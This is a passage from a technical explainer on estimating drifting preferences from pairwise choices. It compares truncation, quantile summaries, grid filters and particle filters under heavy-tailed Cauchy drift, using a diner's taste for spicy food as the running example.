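The simplest repair is truncation, which assigns zero probability to values beyond some cut-off. A method that stores θ on a finite grid does this automatically. For the single step just described, truncation has the following effect.

| Cut-off | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| ±100 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| ±1,000 | 0.44 | 8.0 | 0.02 |
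| ±1,000,000 | 0.88 | 252 | 0.02 |

The mean rises by about 0.15 for each tenfold increase in the cut-off, which may be tolerable. The standard deviation roughly triples each time, so any rule that uses it, such as one for deciding whether to ask another question, depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Daly and colleagues saw the same thing when they discarded extreme draws from one of their simulations. Discarding 1% made the averages stable across runs, but raising that to 10% cut the variance from 1,955 to 171. In their view, the analyst is then choosing the variance instead of estimating it.

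Student-t steps change the belief less abruptly. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the posterior mean exists under any Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom, because the prior mean exists and the probability of the answers never exceeds 1. The same argument applies at each drift step, so the filtered mean exists if the first prior and the steps both have more than one degree of freedom. The filtered variance exists if both have more than two.

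Just above one degree of freedom, however, the mean exists but sample averages converge to it too slowly to be usable. With k degrees of freedom between 1 and 2, the error of an average over N samples shrinks like N^(−(1−1/k)). Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples at k = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at k = 1.1, compared with 4 times when the variance exists. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) describes a similar fragility in economics, where small changes in the assumed distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists under a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion.

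Raising k further makes the average usable but reduces the ability to follow jumps, as Kitagawa's comparison showed for 5 degrees of freedom. His mixture of no change and a wide Gaussian looks like a better compromise, since it followed the jumps and, with a Gaussian first prior, keeps every moment finite. The width of the wide Gaussian limits how large a plausible jump can be, much as a cut-off would.

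### Remedies that change the decision rule

A system can also keep the Cauchy belief and summarise it with quantiles, which always exist, instead of a mean. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* uses quantile intervals to summarise its posteriors under Cauchy drift. Simulation also estimates quantiles well. In the uniform case, where Daly and colleagues' averages varied by £14 between runs, the median was £6.00 every time, and even the 99th percentile, about £300, varied by less than £1.

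Predicted choice probabilities also always exist, because σ(θ·Δ) lies between 0 and 1. A system that only has to predict the next choice needs nothing else. The heart-scan results suggest that these probabilities are fairly insensitive to the tail, since the priors that gave 10.02 and 2.73 for the same coefficient predicted almost equally well.

However, neither summary reflects how much is at stake. Suppose a new dish has a 90% chance of being better for the diner by 0.5 and a 10% chance of being worse by 50. The median difference is +0.5 and the predicted probability that the diner picks it is 56%, so both rules favour it, even though its expected utility is lower by 4.55. A modeller who chose heavy tails because a person might care enormously about something would be ignoring that possibility when deciding by either rule.

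Pairwise rules can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally probable weight vectors rank dishes A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The medians of the utility differences form the same cycle. Such cycles can occur with two features but not with one.

Bounding utility keeps some information about the stakes. The system passes each utility through a function that levels off, such as 10·tanh(u/10), and takes the average, which always exists because the values are bounded. An outcome can count as very bad, but only up to the bound, and the modeller has to defend that bound as a judgement about the person's welfare.

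Normalised utility rescales each candidate weight vector before averaging, for instance to length 1. This treats every candidate's preferences as equally intense. With a single feature it leaves only the sign, so θ = 0.1 and θ = 100 become the same preference. Dividing by one particular weight is riskier. Daly and colleagues show that dividing by the weight on price, to express utility in money, produces a ratio without a mean even when the belief is Gaussian. Carson (2019) adds that the correctly calculated standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because the price weight might be arbitrarily close to zero, and proposes writing that weight as an exponential to keep it positive. Daly and colleagues prefer to give the money value its own distribution, so that no division is needed.

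### Does the tail describe the person?

Comparisons barely distinguish between very large values of θ. At a feature difference of 1, choosing the hotter option in all 100 of 100 comparisons is only 0.5% more probable under θ = 20 than under θ = 10. The relative probability of the two values therefore depends almost entirely on the model. A narrow Cauchy prior centred on zero makes 10 about four times as probable as 20, while a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation 3 makes it about 17 million times as probable.

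Environmental economists have argued for decades about how to infer a distribution's tail from yes-or-no answers, because they often estimate the value of a public good by asking people whether they would pay a stated sum. Their distributions describe differences between people, whereas a posterior describes uncertainty about one person, but the tail has to be inferred from the same kind of answer. Kerr (2000), in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, fitted several curves to 824 answers about cleaning up a river in New Zealand. Two of them, a log-logistic and a Weibull, had log-likelihoods that matched to one decimal place and gave medians of $44 and $48, but the Weibull's mean was $171 and the log-logistic's was infinite. Kerr concludes that the data can be used to choose between curves only within the range of sums offered in the survey, so better estimation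 can't determine the tail beyond that range.

Asking about larger sums would extend that range. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware whether they would vote for a one-time tax to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird. At $10,000 per household, 23% said yes. A deliberately low estimate of mean willingness to pay was $102 when the analysis included amounts up to $200, and $2,254 when it included amounts up to $10,000. The median was $89 in both cases.

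Parsons and Myers don't believe the larger figure, which would value the bird at over $15 billion in two states where only 12% of respondents had heard of it. They estimate that the average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation, and they think respondents didn't treat the payment as real. But the answers to their follow-up questions didn't account for the tail. Weighting responses by how certain people were lowered the mean only to $1,030, and replacing the stated tax with the amount people expected to pay lowered it to $1,508.

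Survey design also affects the tail. Meyerhoff ran choice experiments, which are closer to the diner's comparisons, with nearly 3,600 people. A strong fat-tail effect appeared when the survey had neither a script urging realistic answers nor a reminder that people could decline every offer. A tail that depends on such a script is weak evidence of a strong preference. However, Ready and Hu, in *Statistical approaches to the fat tail problem for dichotomous choice contingent valuation*, point out that truncating the distribution gives only a lower bound on the mean, and a best guess has to extrapolate beyond the data.

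Some preferences are very strong. Someone with a nut allergy or a religious food rule will refuse certain dishes at any realistic price, and a model with thin tails would keep pulling its estimate of their preference towards indifference. Better questions can also measure part of the tail. If two dishes differ by only a tenth of a grade of heat, a diner with θ = 10 picks the hotter one 73% of the time and a diner with θ = 20 picks it 88% of the time, so a few dozen answers are enough to tell them apart. Asking how much more the diner would pay for the hotter dish works similarly.

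The data still can't constrain the far end of the tail, because people can't taste a thousandth of a grade and every nonzero difference leaves one tail intact. On the log-odds scale, θ = 20 implies that a diner makes the milder choice only once in about 485 million meals, and no real diner is that consistent. That far out, the tail mostly reflects the logistic rule and the assumed drift. A designer can check whether this matters by computing the recommendation with cut-offs of 10 and 1,000. If the two differ, the data don't determine the choice, and the system should ask about a smaller difference or a trade-off before it acts.

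## How does a grid filter work, and what does it cost?

When the diner's θ could only be −2, 0 or 2, a small table gave the exact posterior. A grid filter applies the same arithmetic to a continuous θ. It divides a finite range of θ into M cells and stores one probability for each, so the integrals in the predict-and-update recursion become sums. The errors come from the width of the cells and from leaving out values of θ outside the range.

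### The algorithm

Cell i runs from a_i to b_i, has midpoint m_i and holds probability p_i.

1. **Set up.** Give each cell its share of the first prior. Then compute T_ij, the probability that one drift step takes θ from m_j into cell i. For Cauchy steps this is T_ij = [arctan((b_i − m_j)/γ) − arctan((a_i − m_j)/γ)]/π.
2. **Predict.** The new probability of cell i is the sum over all old cells: p_i⁻ = Σ_j T_ij p_j.
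3. **Update.** Multiply each cell by the probability of the observed answer: w_i = P(y_t | m_i) p_i⁻.
4. **Normalise.** Add up the w_i to get Z_t and set p_i = w_i/Z_t. Go back to step 2 for the next answer.

Suppose the diner's θ is known to be 0, the cells are 0.05 wide and γ is 0.1. After one prediction, the cell around 0 holds 15.6% of the probability, each of its neighbours holds 12.7%, and the cell around θ = 5 holds about 1 part in 16,000. Under Gaussian steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cell around θ = 5 would hold a probability with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. If the diner then starts picking the hotter dish every time, a probability of 1 in 16,000 can grow within a few answers, but the Gaussian probability is too small to recover that quickly.

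The method goes back to Kitagawa's 1987 article, *Non-Gaussian State Space Modeling of Nonstationary Time Series*. The algorithm stores each density either as a step function, as here, or as a series of connected straight lines. Gersch and Kitagawa (1987), in *Smoothness Priors in Time Series*, credit two papers from 1971 with a similar approach and add that fast computers had since made it more feasible. They also mention that Kitagawa's article estimated the changing mean of a yes-or-no series, which is data much like the diner's answers. Engineers who track vehicles call it a point-mass filter, and Duffield and colleagues use a version with a finite set of skill levels for sports players.

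### The range that Cauchy drift needs

The prediction step takes most of the computation. For each of the M new cells, the filter computes a sum over the M old ones, which takes M² multiplications per comparison. If all cells have the same width, T_ij depends only on the distance between the two cells, and a fast Fourier transform can compute all M sums in roughly M log M operations, as Matoušek, Brandner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tensor Train Discrete Grid-Based Filters*.

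The required M depends on how far θ might travel. In the running example, the total of 100 Cauchy steps has scale 10, so it stays within ±637 with probability 99%. Covering that range at a spacing of 0.05 takes about 25,500 cells. If the steps are instead Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, their total has standard deviation 1 and stays within ±2.6 with the same probability. The last row of the table describes a grid with uneven cells.

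| Grid | Cells for one weight | Multiplications per prediction | Cells for three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian drift, even cells | 103 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| Cauchy drift, even cells | 25,500 | 650 million (order of 0.4 million with the Fourier method) | 16.5 trillion |
| Cauchy drift, widening cells | 286 | 82,000 | 23 million |

Even the second row is practical for one weight, but not for three, because storing 16.5 trillion numbers at 8 bytes each would alone take 132 terabytes.

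A grid filter can save computation by skipping transitions and cells with negligible probability. *Universal, Continuous-Discrete Nonlinear Yau Filtering I* (2008) points out that most entries of the transition table are close to zero, so the filter needs much less computation than a naive count suggests. *Efficient grid-based Bayesian estimation of nonlinear low-dimensional systems with sparse non-Gaussian PDFs* (2013) similarly uses the fact that the density is usually negligible in most of the space.

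This works much less well with heavy tails. Suppose a program ignores every transition with a probability below one in a million. From a given cell, Gaussian steps with standard deviation 0.1 then reach about 20 cells of width 0.05, while Cauchy steps of scale 0.1 reach about 1,600, out to a distance of 40. The ignored Cauchy transitions have a total probability of 0.16% at each step. The program would therefore exclude jumps of more than 40, even though about one in seven runs of 100 comparisons would contain one.

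### Cells that widen with distance

A better way to reduce computation is to use fewer cells where θ is very large. Under the choice rule, comparisons barely distinguish between such values, so there is no point in dividing the range from 300 to 330 into 600 cells.

One way to widen the cells gradually is to set θ = sinh z, where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and space the cells evenly in z. Near zero, θ is almost equal to z, and far from zero it grows exponentially. A spacing of 0.05 in z gives cells about 0.05·√(1 + θ²) wide, which is 0.05 at the centre, 0.5 at θ = 10 and 32 at the edge, where θ = ±637. This range is ±7.15 in z and takes 286 cells. Extending it tenfold, to ±6,370, takes 92 more cells, while the even grid would need about 229,000 more.

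The grid loses some detail within each cell. Across the cell at θ = 10, the probability of a milder choice varies by a factor of 1.65, but it is only about 1 in 22,000. If a diner believed to be near 10 picks the milder dish, a jump back below zero is about 70 times as probable as a chance choice at an unchanged θ, so the exact value inside the cell hardly affects the posterior.

The Fourier shortcut doesn't work on the uneven grid, because T_ij no longer depends only on how many cells apart i and j are. In one dimension, the uneven grid still takes only 82,000 plain multiplications, fewer than the Fourier method needs on the even grid. If the comparisons are equally spaced, T also stays the same from one to the next, so the program computes it once.

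Many programs approximate T_ij by the drift density at the cell's midpoint times the cell's width. On the even grid the error is small. The probability of staying in the same cell comes out at 15.9% instead of 15.6%, and the probabilities of all the cells still add up to almost exactly 1. On the uneven grid, this approximation gives a probability of 1.6 that θ stays in its cell at θ = 10, and 101 at the edge of the range. Normalising afterwards doesn't fix this, because distant cells gain more than near ones, and after a few steps nearly all the probability sits at the edges. The arctangent formula in step 1 avoids the problem by integrating the density over the whole cell. *A Computational Method for Estimating Densities of Non‐Gaussian Nonstationary Univariate Time Series* (Hodges and Hale, 1993) changes Kitagawa's formulas in a similar way, integrating the drift density in advance, and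 reports better accuracy and a substantial saving in computing time.

In *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter*, Kitagawa handles a wide range of values by recentering the grid on the most probable value after each observation. When he tracked a simulated radar target in two dimensions, this let him use a window 4 units wide instead of a fixed range of 16.

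His target moved smoothly, but under the diner's Cauchy drift, a moving window of ±10 is too narrow for at least one step in 47% of runs. The window also centres its cells on the current estimate, but the answers are most informative about θ near zero, where the diner is nearly indifferent. The fixed grid with widening cells seems safer for preferences that jump.

### What happens at the edges

A grid covers a finite range, so the filter needs a rule for handling the probability that a drift step would move past the edge. The choice of rule matters little when the steps are small and Gaussian, because only the cells nearest the edge lose much probability. It matters more with Cauchy steps, which can cross the edge from any cell.

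Truncating the range of θ drops the probability outside it. Normalising after every prediction, as Kitagawa recommends, scales up the rest, so the filter computes the posterior on the assumption that θ has never left the range.

An absorbing edge puts all the probability that falls beyond it into the outermost cell. This suits choice data, because values beyond a distant edge predict nearly the same answers as the edge. In the strict version, probability that enters the outermost cell never leaves, so the filter cannot follow a diner who later stops liking spicy food. The outermost cell should therefore keep its ordinary drift steps, which let probability move back inward.

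A reflecting edge folds the excess back into the range. On a range of ±10, a jump from 0 to 25 ends at −5, so a diner who has come to love hot food appears to dislike it mildly. The Fourier method produces a similar error because it wraps the range into a circle. A jump to 12 comes back in at −8 unless the programmer pads the grid with enough empty cells.

The most serious edge error is false certainty after a jump. Suppose the diner's θ starts at 0 and jumps to 8 while the system asks nothing for a period equal to 100 comparisons. A single prediction of scale 10 covers the gap. The diner then picks the hotter dish 20 times out of 20 in one sitting, which is too short for any drift. The table compares the exact posterior with the one from a program that uses the same Cauchy model but truncates the range at ±2.6, the width that was enough for Gaussian drift.

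| | Exact posterior | Range truncated at ±2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of θ | 14 | 2.3 |
| Central 95% interval | 3.2 to 320 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Probability that the next choice is the milder dish | 0.4% | 10% |

The two intervals don't overlap. The edge of the range made the truncated posterior narrow, so it looks like the result of plentiful data. A system that asks questions only while its uncertainty is large would stop asking at this point, with an estimate less than a third of the true value.

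With an absorbing edge at the same place, 97% of the probability would sit in the outermost cell. A program can check for this warning sign after every answer and widen the range when the outermost cells hold more than, say, 1% of the probability. If the cells get wider toward the edges, extending the range adds few cells. The extra range doesn't give the belief a mean, however, so quantiles remain the safer summary.

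Kitagawa measured how the range and the number of cells interact. He again used 500 artificial readings of a trend that jumps but stays within ±1. This time he assumed Gaussian drift, so that he could compare the grid filter with the exact posterior from a Kalman filter. The table shows the error in the filtered distributions.

| Cells | Range ±4 | Range ±8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0079 | 0.2042 |
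| 200 | 0.0015 | 0.0153 |
| 800 | 0.0029 | 0.0010 |
| 6,400 | 0.0027 | 0.0001 |

With few cells, the narrow range is more accurate because its cells are finer. Beyond 200 cells, the narrow range stops improving, while the wide range becomes steadily more accurate. Even a range four times as wide as the true trend limited accuracy, although the drift was Gaussian. Kitagawa concludes that the range matters at least as much as the number of cells.

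### More than one feature

A grid with n cells for each of d weights has n^d cells in total. Shephard (1994), in *Partial non-Gaussian state space*, judged Kitagawa's method feasible only for "1, 2 or perhaps 3" dimensions. *Revisiting the Two-Filter Formula for Smoothing for State-Space Models* (2023) still calls the method impractical for problems with, for example, more than four dimensions. Kitagawa's 2026 paper puts the practical limit on an ordinary desktop computer at about four.

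He estimates that processor speed and memory each grew about a billionfold over the four decades in between. With 100 cells per weight and a full sum over pairs of cells, each added weight multiplies the work by 10,000, so a machine a billion times faster can handle only about two more weights.

He timed a four-dimensional grid filter on 100 radar readings. A grid of 6.25 million cells took 259 seconds, and one of 25 million cells took about half an hour. The smaller grid therefore took 2.6 seconds per reading, a delay that a system asking a person questions could probably hide, while the larger took 18 seconds, which it probably couldn't. Both runs used Gaussian drift, which needs a much smaller range than Cauchy drift.

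If the preference weights drift in independent steps, the program can predict along one axis at a time instead of summing over every pair of cells. For three weights with 286 cells each, this cuts the work per comparison from about 550 trillion multiplications to 20 billion. The shortcut does not carry over directly to the standard multivariate Cauchy distribution, where the weights tend to jump together. It also does not reduce memory use. A fourth weight brings the grid to 6.7 billion cells, which take 54 gigabytes to store a single belief.

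Widening the cells at large values also works less well with several weights. It assumes that large values in the same cell predict nearly the same answers, which is false when two large weights nearly cancel. Suppose the weight on heat is 20 and the weight on price is −20, and the diner compares a hot, expensive dish with a mild, cheap one. The cells there are 1 wide along each axis, so within one cell the utility difference runs from −1 to 1 and the probability of picking the hot dish from 27% to 73%. The grid must then be finer at large values, so the figure of 23 million cells for three weights is a lower limit for people with strong opposing preferences.

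The tensor train tries to get past this limit by storing the table of n^d probabilities as a chain of small matrices. The probability of a cell is the product of one matrix per weight. If the matrices are no larger than R × R, the chain takes about n·d·R² numbers to store. For four weights with 286 cells each and R = 10, that is 114,400 numbers instead of 6.7 billion.

Matoušek and colleagues built two tensor-train filters. In their tests, ordinary grids ran out of memory above three dimensions, but the tensor-train filters still ran. On a two-dimensional tracking problem, the basic version's error differed from the ordinary grid's by less than 0.04%, and a faster Fourier version's error differed by up to 5.7%. From three dimensions upwards, however, they saw numerical instabilities and negative probabilities, and they call their results a proof of concept.

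The negative values come from the approximation, not from a programming fault. *Aspects of density approximation by tensor trains* (Ajgl and Straka, 2025) shows how they arise with two weights, where the grid is a matrix and the standard approximation adds up products of one curve per weight. The first product has the same sign everywhere. Each later product uses curves orthogonal to the first pair, so those curves must change sign. Stopping after a few products therefore leaves some cells below zero. Approximating the square root of the density and squaring the result doesn't solve the problem, because squaring enlarges the matrices, and shrinking them again brings the negative values back.

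This works poorly for heavy-tailed beliefs. The tail consists of small positive numbers, which the filter needs to detect a jump, and a small error can turn them negative. The matrices must also be larger when the weights are correlated, which happens whenever a comparison trades one feature against another. For example, after a diner picks a spicy, expensive dish over a mild, cheap one, a strong dislike of high prices is plausible only together with a strong taste for spice.

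It is much simpler to keep a separate grid for each weight, so that four weights need 4 × 286 cells. If the weights start out and drift independently, this is exact as long as the two options in every comparison differ in only one feature. But some of those comparisons are nearly useless, because almost everyone picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical dishes, and the choice reveals little about how much they care about price. Questions that trade one feature against another are more informative, but after such questions separate grids are only an approximation, because they lose the link between the taste for heat and the dislike of high prices.

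## How does a particle filter work, and when do its weights collapse?

A grid filter stores a probability for every cell, even though many cells hold almost none, and with four features it needs billions of cells. A particle filter stores the belief as N sampled values of θ, called particles, which lie closest together where θ is most probable. With four features, each particle takes five numbers, four for θ and one for its weight, so 100,000 particles take 500,000 numbers. Below, "weight" means the weight of a particle, and the d numbers in θ are called its components.

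### One update by hand

*A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* (Doucet and Johansen, 2008) dates particle filtering to 1993. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, has four steps.

1. **Set up.** Draw N values of θ from the first prior and give each the weight 1/N.
2. **Move.** Add a separate random drift step to each particle.
3. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed answer at its new value. Divide all the weights by their sum.
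4. **Resample.** Draw N particles from the current set, with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight. Reset all weights to 1/N and go back to step 2 for the next answer.

Step 2 uses the drift distribution as the proposal, so the new answer does not affect how the particles move. Better proposals take the answer into account and can work with fewer particles.

Suppose five equally weighted particles lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 after the drift step, and the diner picks the hotter dish.

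| Particle | Probability of this answer | New weight | Expected copies among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.76 |

The five probabilities in the second column add up to 2.5, so their mean is 0.50. This is the filter's estimate of Z_t, the probability of this answer before it was observed. The squares of the probabilities add up to 1.65, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 2.5²/1.65 = 3.8. Averages over the five weighted particles are therefore roughly as precise as averages over 3.8 independent samples from the posterior.

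Step 4 can use several schemes. Multinomial resampling draws each of the five copies independently, and on average 3.0 of the five values remain. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the particles at five evenly spaced points, starting from a random one. If the first point is 0.1, the new set is −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2. On average, 3.8 values remain. Both schemes give each particle the right number of copies on average, but Doucet and Johansen recommend systematic resampling, which is very easy to program and does better in most cases. They also advise computing any estimates before resampling, because resampling adds noise.

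### What resampling gains and loses

Without step 4, each particle's weight would be a product of the probabilities of all the answers so far. These products become increasingly unequal until a few particles carry nearly all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy. Doucet and Johansen demonstrate it by tracking the volatility of a simulated price series with 1,000 particles. Without resampling, only a few tens of particles had significant weight after 10 steps, and a single particle dominated after 50. The filter's estimate moved away from the truth while its reported standard deviation shrank almost to zero. With resampling, many particles had significant weight throughout.

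They also give an example in which the gain from resampling can be calculated. The target is 1,000 independent standard Gaussians, sampled one after another using Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1.2. (They print 1.2 as the variance, but their results match a standard deviation of 1.2.) Estimating the target's normalising constant to within about 10% takes about 2 × 10²³ particles without resampling and about 10,000 with it.

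However, resampling replaces different values with copies of the same one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters*, call this loss of variety impoverishment and describe it as the counterpart of degeneracy. Particles that were spread too widely before resampling are packed too closely after it, and more severe degeneracy leads to more severe impoverishment.

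The next drift step separates the copies. Under Cauchy drift of scale 0.1, two copies of one particle are typically 0.2 apart after a single step. Under Kitagawa's mixture of no change and a wide Gaussian, where θ does not change in 99% of steps, 98% of pairs would still be identical. A particle filter for that model therefore loses variety much faster than one for Cauchy drift, although the two models fitted his data about equally well. Static parameters such as γ have no drift to separate their copies, so their loss of variety is permanent.

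It makes sense to resample only when necessary, because multinomial resampling discards about 37% of the particles even when all the weights are equal. After 100 such rounds, only about 19 of 1,000 starting values still have descendants, even though the answers contained no information. Answers to comparisons are often nearly this uninformative. *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (2022) calls an observation weakly informative if its likelihood is nearly constant over typical values of the hidden state. For example, if the diner's particles are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, one answer lowers the ESS only to 98% of N. The usual rule is to carry the unequal weights forward and resample when the ESS falls below N/2.

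### A guarantee for comparisons

For choices, a simple bound limits how much damage one answer can do. Let w_i be the probability of the observed answer at particle i, and suppose the weights were equal beforehand. Because w_i lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than w_i itself, so

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≥ Σ w_i = N p̂,

where p̂ is the average of the w_i, which is the probability that the filter gave this answer in advance. An answer predicted at 0.5 leaves an ESS of at least N/2, and one predicted at 0.1 leaves at least N/10. If the weights were already unequal, the same reasoning gives a weaker bound of p̂² times the old ESS. With the N/2 rule, an answer predicted at 0.5 therefore leaves at least N/8.

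A single comparison collapses the weights only if the filter assigned a low probability to the observed answer. When the model is right, answers with a predicted probability of 1% or less occur in at most 1% of comparisons. So if the program resamples after every comparison, the ESS falls below N/100 at most once in a hundred comparisons on average, apart from errors in p̂ itself.

Suppose 1,000 particles all lie at θ = 10 after a long run of hotter choices. In the next drift step, about 3 of them jump below 0. The diner then picks the milder dish, which is very improbable at θ = 10 but likely below 0, so these three particles receive nearly all the weight and the ESS drops from 1,000 to 3 or 4. The exact posterior is then a broad curve over negative values with its median near −10, but the filter represents it by three random draws, each with a one in ten chance of falling below −90. In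 about 4% of runs, no particle jumps below 0.

Allowing for blunders makes the collapse less severe. If the model assumes that the diner picks at random in 2% of meals, every answer has a probability of at least 1%, so the ESS after one answer from equal weights is at least N/100. In the example it falls to about 55 instead of 3 or 4, because the particles at 10 keep most of the weight. The filter then needs additional milder choices before its estimate moves.

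The guarantee weakens quickly when the program weights the particles by several answers at once, such as when the diner returns a form with 20 comparisons. Each w_i is then a product of 20 probabilities. If the program gave each answer a probability of 0.6 given the ones before it, p̂ is 0.6²⁰ and the bound is about 0.00004N. With 1,000 particles this is 0.04, which guarantees nothing because the ESS is always at least 1.

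The ESS may be much higher than the bound. Suppose every comparison concerns heat, the probability of picking the hotter dish is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the particles, and the diner picks the hotter dish 12 times out of 20. The bound is then 0.0000004N, but the ESS is about 0.37N, because all 20 answers are evidence about that one probability and many particles have a value near 0.6.

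Precise numerical readings have no such guarantee, even when they are unsurprising. Suppose the particles follow a standard Gaussian and the diner could report θ directly, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A report of exactly 0, the most probable value in advance, reduces the ESS to 1.4% of N. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the ESS falls to 0.14% of N. The more precise the reading, the fewer particles fit it. A comparison has only two possible answers, so at least one of them must fit at least half the particles.

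A high ESS doesn't show that the filter is accurate. Doucet and Johansen warn that poor filters can have evenly distributed weights, for instance if no particle is near a sharp peak of the posterior. This happens easily with choice data. Suppose all the particles lie between 3 and 5 while the diner's θ is 20. At a feature difference of 1, every particle gives a hotter choice a probability between 95% and 99.3%, so the weights stay almost equal and the ESS stays above 99.9% of N. The filter predicts these choices quite well but greatly underestimates how much the diner would give up for heat.

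### What heavy-tailed drift changes

A particle filter can only find a new value of θ if some particle lands near it. In the running example, suppose that all 1,000 particles lie at 0 when the diner's θ jumps by +4. The probability that a Cauchy step of scale 0.1 exceeds 4 is

1/2 − arctan(40)/π = 0.008,

so about 8 particles land beyond 4 in the same step. Each hotter choice then roughly doubles their weight relative to the particles that stayed near 0. After seven such choices, the original 8 carry about as much weight as all of those, and further jumps in the meantime speed up the recovery.

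With Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1, a step beyond 4 is 40 standard deviations out, so practically no particle would ever take one. The particles can reach 4 only through many small steps, as each choice of the hotter dish gives more weight to those slightly closer to 4. Roughly, the diner would have to pick the hotter dish more than 100 times in a row before the average particle reached 4. Adding particles hardly helps, because the exact posterior under the Gaussian model moves just as slowly.

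The recovery depends on a small, random number of particles. The number beyond 4 varies between runs by about 3 either way, so two filters given the same answers can produce jump probabilities that differ by a third. With 100 particles, 45% of runs have no particle beyond 4 after the first step, so recovery can't begin until a later step.

The other drawback is that particles scatter even when the diner's taste has not changed. About 6% of them move by more than 1 at every step, and in that case most of these are wasted. The waste is modest for a single component, but one particle at 300 can shift the average substantially, so the filter should report the median instead.

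Kitagawa (2014), in *Computational aspects of sequential Monte Carlo filter and smoother*, measured how a particle filter's accuracy depends on the number of particles. He again used 500 noisy readings whose mean jumps between −1, 0 and 1. He compared the particle filter with a Kalman filter for Gaussian drift and with a grid filter for Cauchy drift. The error is the squared difference between the two filters' cumulative distributions, summed over all values and all 500 readings. The table gives averages over 100 runs, except in the last column, which gives the time for one run on a single processor core.

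| Particles | Error, Gaussian drift | Error, Cauchy drift | Spread of log-likelihood, Cauchy | Seconds, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.22 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 4.13 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.12 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.04 | 63 |

With few particles, the Cauchy filter needs about ten times as many as the Gaussian one for the same accuracy. The gap shrinks as N grows and is gone at a million particles. Much of it is due to the small scale of his Cauchy steps, 0.006, which meant that only about 2 particles in 1,000 moved up by more than 1 at each reading. A filter with 100 particles had one such particle about every five readings, so it often missed the start of a jump. The running example has a scale 17 times larger, so far more particles jump.

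The spread of the log-likelihood across runs limits how finely a particle filter can compare drift models. In Kitagawa's earlier comparison, the log-likelihoods of the best jump models differed by less than 0.5. A filter with 1,000 particles could not have ranked them, because its log-likelihood varies by about 2 from run to run.

Smoothing is less accurate than filtering because it relies on each particle's stored past values, and repeated resampling leaves few different values for the early readings. With 1,000 particles and Cauchy drift, the error was 4.1 for the filtered posterior, 6.0 for the smoothed posterior when each estimate used only about the next 30 readings, and 23.7 when it used all the later ones. Kitagawa therefore recommends using only the next 20 to 50 readings, although using more than 100 worked best with millions of particles.

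For a single component, even the crude method is fast enough that a person answering questions would barely notice the delay. A million particles took about an eighth of a second per reading. Comparisons would concentrate the weights less than his numerical readings did, but they would also leave a wider posterior for the particles to cover.

### Many features

Particle filters' reputation for failing in high dimensions comes largely from work in weather forecasting, where the hidden state has millions of components. In *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues (2008) simulated a state of independent standard Gaussian components, with one noisy reading of each. With 200 components, the filter needed at least 10¹¹ particles. *Ensemble Kalman methods for high-dimensional hierarchical dynamic space-time models* (2017) also found that the number of particles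 needed for a stable estimate of the log-likelihood grew exponentially with the dimension.

According to Snyder and colleagues, weight collapse depends on the variance of the log-likelihood across particles, τ² (this τ is not the temperature), and the dimension matters only through this variance. If the log-weights are roughly Gaussian, the particles that contribute most to the posterior have log-weights τ² above the average, or τ standard deviations. The share of particles that far out is on the order of e^(−τ²/2), so the filter needs on the order of e^(τ²/2) particles to have even one there. *Improving particle filter performance by smoothing observations* (2017) gives the same exponent.

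*What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder, 2015) gives a formula for τ² in Gaussian problems. When belief and noise are both standard Gaussians, each reading y adds 1/2 + y² to τ², or 2.5 on average. After two hundred readings τ² is about 500, so the rule gives an N of around e²⁵⁰, far more than 10¹¹. The Gaussian approximation is inaccurate this far into the tail, so the rule is useful for estimating how fast N must grow but not for choosing N.

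Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, define an effective dimension, which adds up how uncertain each observed direction of the state is relative to the noise. If this sum stays finite, the weights don't collapse, however many components the state has. *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (2014) notes that a filter can work even with infinitely many components if the likelihood contains little information.

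The weights can still collapse when the observation noise is heavy-tailed. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, tested this because an oceanographic study had proposed Cauchy noise as a way to avoid collapse. They drew the state from d independent standard Gaussians, added Cauchy noise, and recorded the largest weight among n particles. They used d = 10, 50 and 400, with n = d^2.5, which gave 316, 17,676 and 3,200,000 particles. Despite the added particles, the largest weight moved towards 1, the value at which collapse is complete.

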